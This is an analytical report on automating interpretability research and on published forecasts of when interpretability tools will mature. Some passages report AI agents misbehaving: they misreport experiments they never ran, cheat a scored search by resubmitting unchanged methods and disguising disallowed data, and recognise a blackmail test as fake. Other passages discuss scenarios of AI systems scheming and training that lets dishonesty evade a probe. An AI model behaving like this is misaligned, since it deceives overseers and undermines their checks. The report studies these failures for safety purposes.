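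Haklay and colleagues tested whether the agent was using its evidence by mixing the experimental results with scrambled versions. Accuracy dropped sharply once the scrambled share passed 70%, so the agent wasn't relying on memory alone. Below that level, accuracy changed little. The agent may have picked out the real pattern despite the noise or filled in the gaps from memory.

Two explanations can also fit the same results. Suppose every test prompt has a name just before the blank. A head that attends to the previous word and a head that attends to the latest name would then behave identically. Telling them apart requires a prompt in which the previous word isn't a name. The agent often wrote new prompts of this kind, which the simpler system couldn't do, but when only the final explanation is scored, a lucky guess scores as well as a careful investigation.

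Haklay and colleagues also tried a test that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change what the model predicts, so the size of the change serves as a distance between them. For each head, let a be its average distance from the other heads in its group and b its average distance from the nearest other group. The head's score is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

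A head with a = 0.2 and b = 0.5 scores 0.6, and a head gets a negative score if it is closer to another group than to its own. For the Mary-and-John circuit in GPT-2 Small, the experts' groups averaged 0.21, the agent's 0.03 and random groups −0.28. On this evidence, the agent's groupings were better than chance but worse than the experts'. However, the score depends only on the grouping, so replacing every explanation with nonsense would not change it.

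### Circuits with known answers

Khan and colleagues avoided the problems of memory and incomplete answers with 84 small networks, presented in June 2026, that were each trained to follow a known program, such as one that calculates what fraction of the letters so far are "x". The programs specify the true role of each of the 163 parts in the circuits. An agent received the circuit and a few examples of inputs and outputs. It observed each part, formed a hypothesis and tested it by altering the network, trying up to three hypotheses per part.

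The researchers ran the agent on four language models. They also tested three of these models on a real ten-part circuit that Llama 3 8B uses to add three numbers.

| Model running the agent | Parts put in the right category | Tasks identified | Code that ran without error | Real circuit: parts explained correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 63% | 52% | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 75% | 93% | 8 of 10 |
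| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 83% | 80% | 1 of 10 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 67% | 25% | 62% | – |

The task in the first column is easier than it looks, because there were only five categories and 72 of the 163 parts belonged to one of them. An agent that always chose that category would have been right 44% of the time.

Gemini's results are the most worrying because it was the best at working out what the small networks did, but explained only one part of the real circuit correctly. It often assumed that a part whose activity indicated the answer must help to produce it. Ten parts from one circuit are a small sample, but the reversal suggests that a high score on small artificial networks may not carry over to a real model.

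The agents were better at forming hypotheses than at testing them. In a sample of 17 parts that people checked, nearly all the hypotheses from the three stronger models followed from what the agent had observed. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but almost half of its code failed to run. Claude's code nearly always ran, but its tests were more often incomplete. One agent guessed that a part detected spam by combining information from earlier words, then planned a test that didn't check whether the part combined anything.

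When Khan and colleagues removed the testing stage, the share of tasks identified fell by only 1 to 14 percentage points, depending on the model. The first guesses were therefore often right, which may be why the simpler system in the March study did so well. The tests were still needed to tell which guesses were right.

An agent may not test its explanations if it isn't told how to proceed. Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code without such instructions. It identified the task 77% of the time, as often as their own agent running on the same model, but it altered the network to check its explanation in only 15 cases. In four cases it never loaded the network and worked only from the examples, so those answers provide no evidence about the network, even if they identify the task correctly.

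Chenhao Tan describes worse cases, including an agent that claimed to have measured the effect of removing parts of a model when its code had not done so. Another claimed to have validated a circuit but had only checked that each part was on the list it had started with. Tan and his collaborators are building a second agent to look for such failures. It checks whether the code follows the plan, whether repeating the work gives the same results, and whether the findings hold in new settings. He admits that they don't know how to evaluate the second agent either.

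### Research that a program can score

Much of this trouble comes from trying to judge explanations directly. Researchers could instead judge an interpretability method by whether it helps someone predict what a model will do. This requires questions that take a lot of compute to answer by running the model many times, but whose answers a program can check. Two such questions are how well a model would do at a task with the best possible prompt, and which of several training examples would improve the model most.

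One agent would use some of the questions to develop a method. A second agent would then answer questions the first had never seen, once with the method and once without it. The method's score would depend on how much it improved the answers and how much computing it saved. If a method reduced the number of model runs needed for a correct answer from 1,000 to 100, it would score well whether or not anyone found its explanations convincing. Agents could then improve interpretability methods by trial and error, without a person judging each attempt. A few dozen questions might be enough to start with.

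This is a good argument for automating work towards level 2, because the score measures exactly the advantage over behavioural testing that level 2 requires. The argument is weaker for the higher levels, because the best-scoring method might be an opaque predictor that teaches people nothing about the model. It might also miss a plan that unfolds over much longer texts than those in the questions. Some safety research also starts from a question that nobody can yet turn into a score, such as what would count as a model seeking power. Using a language model as the judge wouldn't solve this, because an agent that tried thousands of methods would eventually find some that exploited the judge's biases.

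The best evidence on how agents perform when they have a clear score comes from outside interpretability, in research on training models to behave better. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes agents that looked for ways to reduce ten faults, including deception and flattery, in small language models. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and could read one another's results. They tested each method by training a model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and a separate program then scored the model. For all ten faults, the leading method also improved the model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen.

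The researchers also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods, and their proposals covered seven of the faults. On all seven, the agents found a better method than the best human proposal, after 6.4 hours on average. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 an hour for the people.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The people had up to eight hours to write down an idea and could not test and revise it. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Even if all 150 methods were equally good, noise alone would put the best score about 2.6 standard deviations above the average.

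The researchers also started 30 new runs from a human idea and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas made no difference. So experienced researchers had little to add to the search when the goal was clear and a program could score each attempt, though they had already contributed a great deal by deciding which faults mattered and how to measure them.

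### Research without a score

A human researcher usually has to decide what would count as an answer, and when to give up on an approach. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) tested whether AI agents could make these decisions by giving them the central questions of two AI papers that weren't yet public. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 for model usage, and further credit for experiments. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

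The agents did all the engineering without help, and their first ideas were close to the authors' own. But they tested those ideas on small datasets they had put together by hand or made up, then presented weak negative results as findings. Both agents dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that. They finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. Other AI systems reviewed the drafts along the way and raised many of the objections the authors later made, but the agents responded mostly by adding caveats.

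Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate. An agent with a one-in-three chance of success would still fail both times in 44% of cases. The authors also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have favoured their own approach. But Kirgis and colleagues saw nearly all the same failures when they repeated one of the trials with GPT-5.6 Sol, so the problem wasn't limited to one model.

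These weaknesses would be a serious problem in interpretability, where some of the most important decisions have been to stop a line of work. An agent told in 2024 to lower the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders would probably have done well. But it would have had no reason to check whether the features were useful, the question that led DeepMind's team to move away from sparse autoencoders.

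Even ambitious plans for automation tend to leave the choice of question to a person. Barez's research agenda, *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, proposes a system for experts who know nothing about neural networks. A doctor would still have to notice that a model's diagnosis seemed wrong and ask for the reasons, but an agent would then choose the interpretability tools, locate the faulty assumption and correct the model.

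### How much faster the whole could go

If agents speed up some of the jobs and not others, the slow ones soon dominate. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, of which 70 go on work that agents can do ten times faster and 30 on work that they can't speed up. The 70 hours shrink to 7, so the project takes 37 hours and runs 2.7 times faster. In general, if agents do a fraction f of the work s times faster, the whole speeds up by

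1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If agents can do 70% of the work (f = 0.7), even infinitely fast agents would make the project only 3.3 times faster. If they could do 90% of the work ten times faster, the project would take 19 hours, which is 5.3 times faster. At this stage, progress on checking and on choosing questions would therefore help more than faster labelling.

The 70% is an illustration, and nobody has measured the real share. A factor of 2.7 would cut the rough estimate for cataloguing one model's circuits from two million hours to 740,000, so 200 people could finish in under two years instead of five.

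The calculation assumes that researchers can rely on the agents' work. If they had to spend 20 extra hours per project repeating the agents' experiments and reading their code, the project would take 57 hours and the speed-up would fall to about 1.8. With 63 extra hours, there would be no speed-up. Mistakes discovered later would also reduce it. If half of all projects turned out to be wrong and had to start again, each sound result would take 74 hours on average, a speed-up of 1.4. An undetected mistake could waste even more time, because other researchers would build on it.

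Spot checks work well for an assistant that makes honest mistakes at random, but less well for one that cheats. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts they monitored. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of scoring higher by chance. In some others, it disguised training data that the rules didn't allow. A person who rechecked a random tenth of the attempts would have found about four of the 39 cases. If an assistant cheated only when the stakes were high, checks on routine work would make it look more honest than it was.

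In that study a program measured the result, which limited how much an agent could gain by cheating. Interpretability research often lacks this safeguard. Chen and colleagues cite an argument by Bowkis and others that automated researchers can be dangerous on tasks where flawed human judgement lets errors through. The danger is greatest if the automated researcher is a copy of the model under study, because the developer would be relying on a possibly dishonest model to report its own dishonesty.

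To show a large speed-up, researchers would need to measure the time people save. They could randomly assign several dozen open questions about real models to teams with agents or teams without them. An answer would count only if it passed tests fixed in advance, including on prompts the team had never seen. The researchers would count every hour people spent, including time spent on checking and on results they later threw away. They could also mix in some circuits with known answers to measure how many mistakes each team missed. If the teams with agents needed a third of the hours per correct answer and missed no more mistakes than the other teams, that would be good evidence of a threefold speed-up. The interpretability experiments of 2026 mostly scored the agents' answers, which is little evidence of how much work the agents would save a researcher who had to check those answers.

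## Published forecasts and expert surveys

Anyone who forecasts when interpretability will mature has to guess how hard the problem is, how many people will work on it and how much of the work AI systems will do. Few people have published a date, and some who have would benefit from being believed.

Amodei gave two dates in April 2025. In a July 2025 interview with Wiblin, Neel Nanda described what he thought the field could realistically achieve, but did not say when. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the effects of AI, published *AI 2040*, a detailed story about the years up to 2040. In the story, interpretability does not clearly beat ordinary observation of a model's behaviour until 2035. A critic called that too slow, and someone who replied offered other dates. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed a much larger group, AI researchers, in October 2023 and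 reported their views in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

None of these people used the four levels of maturity, so the levels in the table are approximate.

| Who | When | Level | Date | Conditions | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, personal bet | April 2025 | 3, even for very advanced AI | 2030–2035 | The current trajectory continues | Heads Anthropic, which hopes to sell interpretability |
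| Amodei, Anthropic's goal | April 2025 | 3 | By 2027 | Better odds if others join the effort | Same |
| Nanda, interviewed by Wiblin | July 2025 | Between 2 and 3; level 4 unlikely in time | None | Competition pushes companies to deploy powerful AI | Leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team |
| AI Futures Project | July 2026 | A firm level 2 | 2035 | The US and China agree to slow down in 2029 | Campaigns for such an agreement |
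| Critic of the scenario | July 2026 | At least a firm level 2 | Well before 2035 | The field keeps growing and AI helps | Not stated |
| Person who replied | July 2026 | "Modestly useful", then "very useful" | 2029, then 2035 | The scenario's agreement | Not stated |
| Researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | Users can learn the true reasons for a choice | 61% gave it less than a 40% chance for 2028 | None | Publish AI research |

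### Amodei's bet and Anthropic's goal

Amodei wants an "MRI for AI", which is roughly level 3. This checkup would have a high probability of finding many kinds of problem in a state-of-the-art model, including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses that a jailbreak could exploit. It would also identify the model's general strengths and weaknesses. The developer would correct the problems through training and then scan the model again.

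Amodei wrote that he would bet strongly on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose model problems within 5 to 10 years (between 2030 and 2035). Anthropic's goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027 sounds like much the same achievement, three to eight years earlier. The two are consistent if the bet is what Amodei expects and the goal is what he wants his company to attempt. He gave no probability of reaching the goal, and he called the task Herculean.

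The 2027 date probably reflects when people would need the tools as much as when the tools would be ready. Amodei thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he considered it basically unacceptable for people to be totally ignorant of how such systems work. If he was right about when both the AI and the MRI would arrive, the MRI would come three to nine years after the systems it was most needed for.

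His main evidence was recent progress. He wrote that a year earlier, researchers couldn't trace a network's thoughts or identify millions of concepts inside it, and now they could. But extrapolating from a field's best year tends to produce forecasts that are too early. Researchers identified those concepts with sparse autoencoders, which Google DeepMind's team had made a lower priority the month before he wrote.

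Amodei also had a reason to sound confident, since his essay invited readers to apply for jobs on Anthropic's interpretability team, and a field close to success attracts more applicants than one that is stuck. His bet will be hard to judge because "strongly" could mean 70% or 95%, and he proposed no test for deciding when an MRI exists.

### Nanda's more modest aim

Nanda once hoped that researchers would fully reverse-engineer AI models. By July 2025 he thought this ambition was probably dead. According to Wiblin, Nanda had gone from seeing a low chance that mechanistic interpretability would be an "incredibly big deal" to a high chance that it would be a medium one.

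His argument depends on timing as well as difficulty. He thinks people won't overcome the obstacles before competition pushes companies to deploy AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. He therefore doesn't need to predict when level 4 will be reached, only that such AI will come first. If governments delayed that AI by decades, his argument would be weaker.

He still thinks detecting deceptive AI with medium reliability would be very helpful, as long as developers combined interpretability with other safeguards. Suppose three safeguards each catch 60% of dangerous cases. If they fail independently, about 6% of cases (0.4³) get past all three, but if they all fail on the same cases, 40% do. A moderately reliable tool could therefore be very useful, provided it catches cases that behavioural tests miss.

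Wiblin suggested that a tool that picks up 90% of the concepts a model is using, 90% of the time, should help people muddle through. How much it helps depends on why it misses things. If the tool can detect an intention to deceive but misses it one time in ten, an auditor who checks on three occasions has only a one in a thousand chance of missing it on all three, assuming the misses are independent. But checking more often won't help if that intention is among the 10% of concepts the tool never picks up.

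In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said his team prefers problems it can study on today's models, where experiments provide better feedback. He thought there were many more such problems than a year earlier, because models keep improving. He included work that uses a model's internals without explaining them, such as steering a model so it doesn't think it is being tested. A team that works this way could keep advancing at level 2 without getting closer to level 4.

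Nanda's stake differs from Amodei's. Nanda's view could make his own field less attractive to recruits and funders, but it also supports the kind of work his team has chosen to do.

### A scenario with useful tools in 2035

The AI Futures Project calls its scenario in *AI 2040* Plan A because it describes what the group thinks should happen. The group explains on the front page that it doesn't expect anyone to carry out the plan, but that the effects it goes on to describe are predictions. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors, also presented the plan as a proposal in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026).

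The 2035 date therefore depends on major changes in how AI is developed. In the scenario, the US and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race to superintelligence (AI that is smarter than people in every way). Companies make all their AI research public, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

An agreement like this could slow interpretability research by leaving researchers with less capable AI assistants, but it could also speed it up by making research public, so that more people could check and extend one another's work. Delaying superintelligence would also make the same tools more useful for safety. If superintelligence arrived in 2040 instead of 2030, tools that arrived in 2035 would come five years before it rather than five years after.

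By 2035 in the story, AI systems are working on interpretability, and researchers can often tell whether a model is lying and sometimes trace the thinking that led to a decision. "Often" and "sometimes" suggest a firm level 2 rather than level 3. Alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, becomes a science only in 2038, and people begin to trust AI in 2039. The story's timeline may therefore put level 3 in the last years of the 2030s.

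A consultant paid by the project to criticise the scenario advised removing every date after the agreement. The consultant thought the pace from then on would depend on things that are very hard to predict, including how fast alignment research goes. This is a good reason to treat 2035 as a plausible date in a story rather than a precise estimate.

Useful tools also might not make anyone safer. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* describes AI 2027, the group's earlier scenario, in which researchers' interpretability tools often catch AI systems scheming, but the companies keep racing because they fear a competitor or China would overtake them. Some researchers suppress harmful features to keep the systems compliant for a few more months. They never understand the systems' motives well enough to change them.

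### The argument that 2035 is too late

The critic of *AI 2040* complained that the scenario is inconsistent. By 2033, only half of citizens have jobs and the median American receives $200,000 a year from AI labour, but interpretability doesn't become clearly useful until 2035. The critic would expect AI capable of replacing so many workers to have transformed interpretability well before then. Without the agreement, AI in the scenario would also have begun improving itself very rapidly around 2029 or 2030, and the critic thinks AI that could do this would greatly help in studying models.

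The scenario could still be consistent despite this reasonable objection. Many jobs may be easier to automate than research, because an employer can quickly check whether the work is right. The agents of 2026 could do all the engineering for a research project and still fail to reach a sound conclusion. Trust is another possible obstacle. Some AI systems in the scenario turn out to have been working against people around 2031. Researchers who suspected this would need to check one AI system's account of another before accepting it. The critic thinks people would probably discover such systems sooner.

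The critic's other argument concerns the field's age and growth:

1. Mechanistic interpretability got its name in 2020, and only a tiny number of people worked on it for several years.
2. Most of the progress came in the last three years, when the field had far more resources.
3. If the field keeps growing, the next three years should bring 1.5 to 6 times as much progress as its entire history. With help from AI, they should bring 4 to 80 times as much.
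4. So the field should not need another nine years to become extremely useful.

Nine years is longer than the field has existed only if the field began in 2020. Amodei dates its early era from 2014, which would make the field 12 years old in 2026. The critic's examples of recent progress are also disputable, because they include sparse autoencoders as well as natural language autoencoders and the J-space. But the argument depends more on the field's growth than on its age, and the growth figures can be tested.

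Suppose progress is proportional to the total effort people have put in, and effort has always grown by a fraction r each year. If that growth continues, progress over the next three years, as a multiple of all earlier progress, will be

(1 + r)³ − 1

Getting 1.5 times all past progress requires an r of 36%, and getting 6 times requires 91%. The range with AI help requires effective effort, the combined work of people and machines, to grow by 71% to 333% a year.

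Growth in the number of researchers alone could plausibly supply the 1.5- to 6-fold increase. The rough headcounts suggest that the field grew by about 80% to 110% a year up to 2025. In three years, a field of 200 people would grow to 500 at 36% a year, or to 1,400 at 91%.

Even if hiring stopped, the next three years could bring more work than all previous years combined. If effort had doubled every year until it reached 200 people, past work would total about 290 person-years. Those 200 people would do 600 person-years of work in the next three years, about twice as much.

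The range with AI help is harder to justify. After three years, the field would have to do the work of 1,000 people at the low end and 16,200 at the high end. Compared with growth alone, AI would have to multiply progress by 2.7 at the low end (4 divided by 1.5) and by 13 at the high end (80 divided by 6). Even if agents did their share of the work instantly, they would have to take over at least 62.5% of it to reach a factor of 2.7 and at least 92.5% to reach 13, assuming the rest went no faster.

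These are averages over three years, so if agents start with a smaller share, they would have to end with a larger one. The low end seems possible. For the high end, agents would soon have to be good at nearly every part of research, including testing and choosing questions, which they did poorly in 2026. Another participant in the exchange would not be surprised if AI became mildly superhuman at most or all of this work within one or two years, once much larger models arrive. That would make the high end more plausible, but the prediction is a guess about models that nobody in the exchange had tested.

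The person who replied to the critic found the criticism reasonable but was moderately less optimistic. They thought interpretability was a bit useful in mid-2026 and, if the scenario's agreement were reached, would be modestly useful in 2029 and very useful in 2035. They thought *AI 2040* probably somewhat understated how useful interpretability would be by 2035, but they didn't expect much of the useful work to be mechanistic interpretability, as opposed to other ways of using a model's internals.

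### If progress is not proportional to effort

The weakest assumption in the calculation is that doubling the effort doubles the progress. Researchers may make the easiest discoveries first, repeat one another's work or spend years on an unsuitable method. The consultant who criticised the dates in *AI 2040* cited psychology as an example, arguing that many very able people have worked in the field for decades without their contributions adding up to robust progress in understanding the mind.

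Total progress could instead grow with the square root of total effort, so that researchers need four times the effort to make twice the progress. Or, more pessimistically, each doubling of total effort could add the same amount of progress. The table shows how much progress the critic's multiples would imply in each case if they are multiples of effort. The last column assumes that total effort has doubled six times since the field's first few person-years.

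| Effort in the next three years, compared with all past effort | Progress if proportional | Progress if it follows the square root | Progress if every doubling adds the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 1.5 times | 0.6 times | 0.2 times |
| 6 times | 6 times | 1.6 times | 0.5 times |
| 4 times, with AI help | 4 times | 1.2 times | 0.4 times |
| 80 times, with AI help | 80 times | 8 times | 1.1 times |

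If each doubling of total effort adds the same amount of progress, even 80 times as much work as the field has done so far would bring only slightly more progress than it has already made. But returns could also increase. Cammarata thinks that each neuron researchers explain helps them explain others, as in a crossword. If total progress grew as total effort to the power of 1.5, new effort equal to 1.5 times all past effort would bring about three times as much progress as the field has made so far. The field has too little history to show which rule fits, and researchers have no agreed measure of progress.

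Even the right multiple would not give a date without an estimate of how far the field still has to go. If the field had covered 10% of the distance to useful tools by 2026, a further six times as much progress would bring it to 70%. If it had covered only 1%, the same multiple would bring it to 7%, and it would need nearly 100 times its progress up to 2026 to finish.

By the same reasoning, total effort over nine years would grow about 16-fold at 36% a year and 343-fold at 91%. If returns are proportional to effort, the tools would arrive in 2035 without extra help from AI only if the field had completed somewhere between 0.3% and 6% of the necessary work by 2026. Such low figures may be plausible, since on Amodei's estimate researchers had found at most about 3% of the features in Claude 3 Sonnet. The critic's argument is therefore much stronger for someone who thinks the field has already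 done a fair share of the work.

### What AI researchers expected in 2023

Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at five leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Among other things, they asked whether users of typical state-of-the-art AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's particular choice. They defined this as the AI correctly explaining its internal decision-making in terms people could understand, whether or not the decision was right.

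| Answer | Probability | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 26% |
| Unlikely | 10–40% | 35% |
| Even odds | About 50% | 20% |
| Likely | 60–90% | 15% |
| Very likely | Above 90% | 5% |

If the middle answer covers 40% to 60%, the average probability was between about 25% and 47%, depending on where respondents' views fell within each answer's range. So most were doubtful, but few considered it almost impossible.

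Grace and colleagues put most of their questions to only some of the respondents. A related question about AI in 2043, for example, received between 649 and 667 answers for each trait it covered. If about 650 people answered the 2028 question, the sampling error on the 61% who answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely" would be only about four percentage points, and the question's wording could affect the result much more.

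Elsewhere in the survey, researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance of being able to take over every occupation by 2116. The two achievements are very similar, yet the dates are 69 years apart. Asking whether a developer's auditors could find most faults might likewise have produced quite different answers from asking whether users could learn a model's reasons.

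The median respondent saw an even chance that at least some state-of-the-art systems in 2043 could be trusted to explain their actions accurately. The median answer for 2028 was only one category lower, even though that question was about "typical" systems, a harder standard, and a date 15 years earlier. Respondents seem to have expected slow progress.

The survey respondents' expectations may also be out of date. They answered the month Anthropic published its first readable features from a tiny language model, well before circuit tracing or natural language autoencoders. Forecasts about AI in general were already changing quickly. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the year by which researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. More capable AI could speed up interpretability, but it would also give researchers more complicated models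 to explain.

### Where the 2027 goal stands

"By 2027" could mean by the start of that year or by its end. Based on the published evidence, Anthropic is unlikely to reach its goal even by the end of 2027.

A generous reader might take "most model problems" to mean just over half. In *AuditBench*, an agent with the best tool found planted flaws in 58% of runs, but that tool worked by prompting. A stricter reader might require interpretability tools to find 90% of serious faults, including those nobody planted.

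Expert reactions in September 2026 also suggest that mechanistic interpretability was not close to reliable detection. OpenAI had faced criticism over design choices in GPT-6 that seemed to weaken its chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. According to *The Story So Far*, some people suggested using mechanistic interpretability to monitor models instead, and alignment and interpretability experts replied that it wasn't good enough yet.

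Some results do show progress towards the goal. Anthropic's researchers used the J-space to study a test that tempts a model to commit blackmail. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did, so its behaviour alone would have earned a perfect score, but words active in its J-space indicated that it had recognised the test as fake. When the researchers suppressed every concept related to fakeness that they could find, the model chose blackmail 7% of the time. However, they already knew which misbehaviour they were looking for, which made the task easier than finding most of a new model's problems.

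Amodei plans to scan a model, correct it and scan it again, which is harder than scanning it successfully once. If a developer trains a model to stop triggering a probe for dishonesty, training may move its representation of dishonesty to a direction that the probe doesn't measure. The next scan would then look clean even though the model was still dishonest. A tool that found 90% of faults in a new model might find far fewer after the developer had used it to guide training. Anthropic would therefore need to test its tools on models it had already tried to correct to show that it had reached the goal.

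Amodei's forecast could still be right even if Anthropic misses its 2027 goal, because at the end of 2027 the field would have two to seven years left to produce the MRI-like tool he described.

### Disagreements about dates and about levels

Amodei and Nanda disagree less than their tone suggests. Nanda doubts that researchers will fully reverse-engineer a model in time, but Amodei's MRI doesn't require that. If a level 3 tool arrived in 2033, Amodei's forecast would be correct, and Nanda could still be right about level 4. They differ on reliability, since Nanda doesn't think people should expect any single safety method to give great confidence in a model. Both worry that companies will deploy very powerful AI before the tools are ready.

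The survey doesn't contradict Amodei's dates either. His bet is for 2030 at the earliest, and a developer could detect most of a model's faults in 2027 without users being able to learn why it made a particular choice. Conversely, AI that explained itself accurately would satisfy the survey question even if nobody had traced any of its circuits.

The critic and the AI Futures Project disagree about when interpretability will clearly beat watching what a model does. If, by 2029, teams with interpretability tools regularly find more unknown faults than equally funded teams of behavioural testers, 2035 will have been too late a forecast. If the tools are only modestly useful by then, the person who replied to the critic will have been right about 2029, and the scenario's date will look more reasonable.
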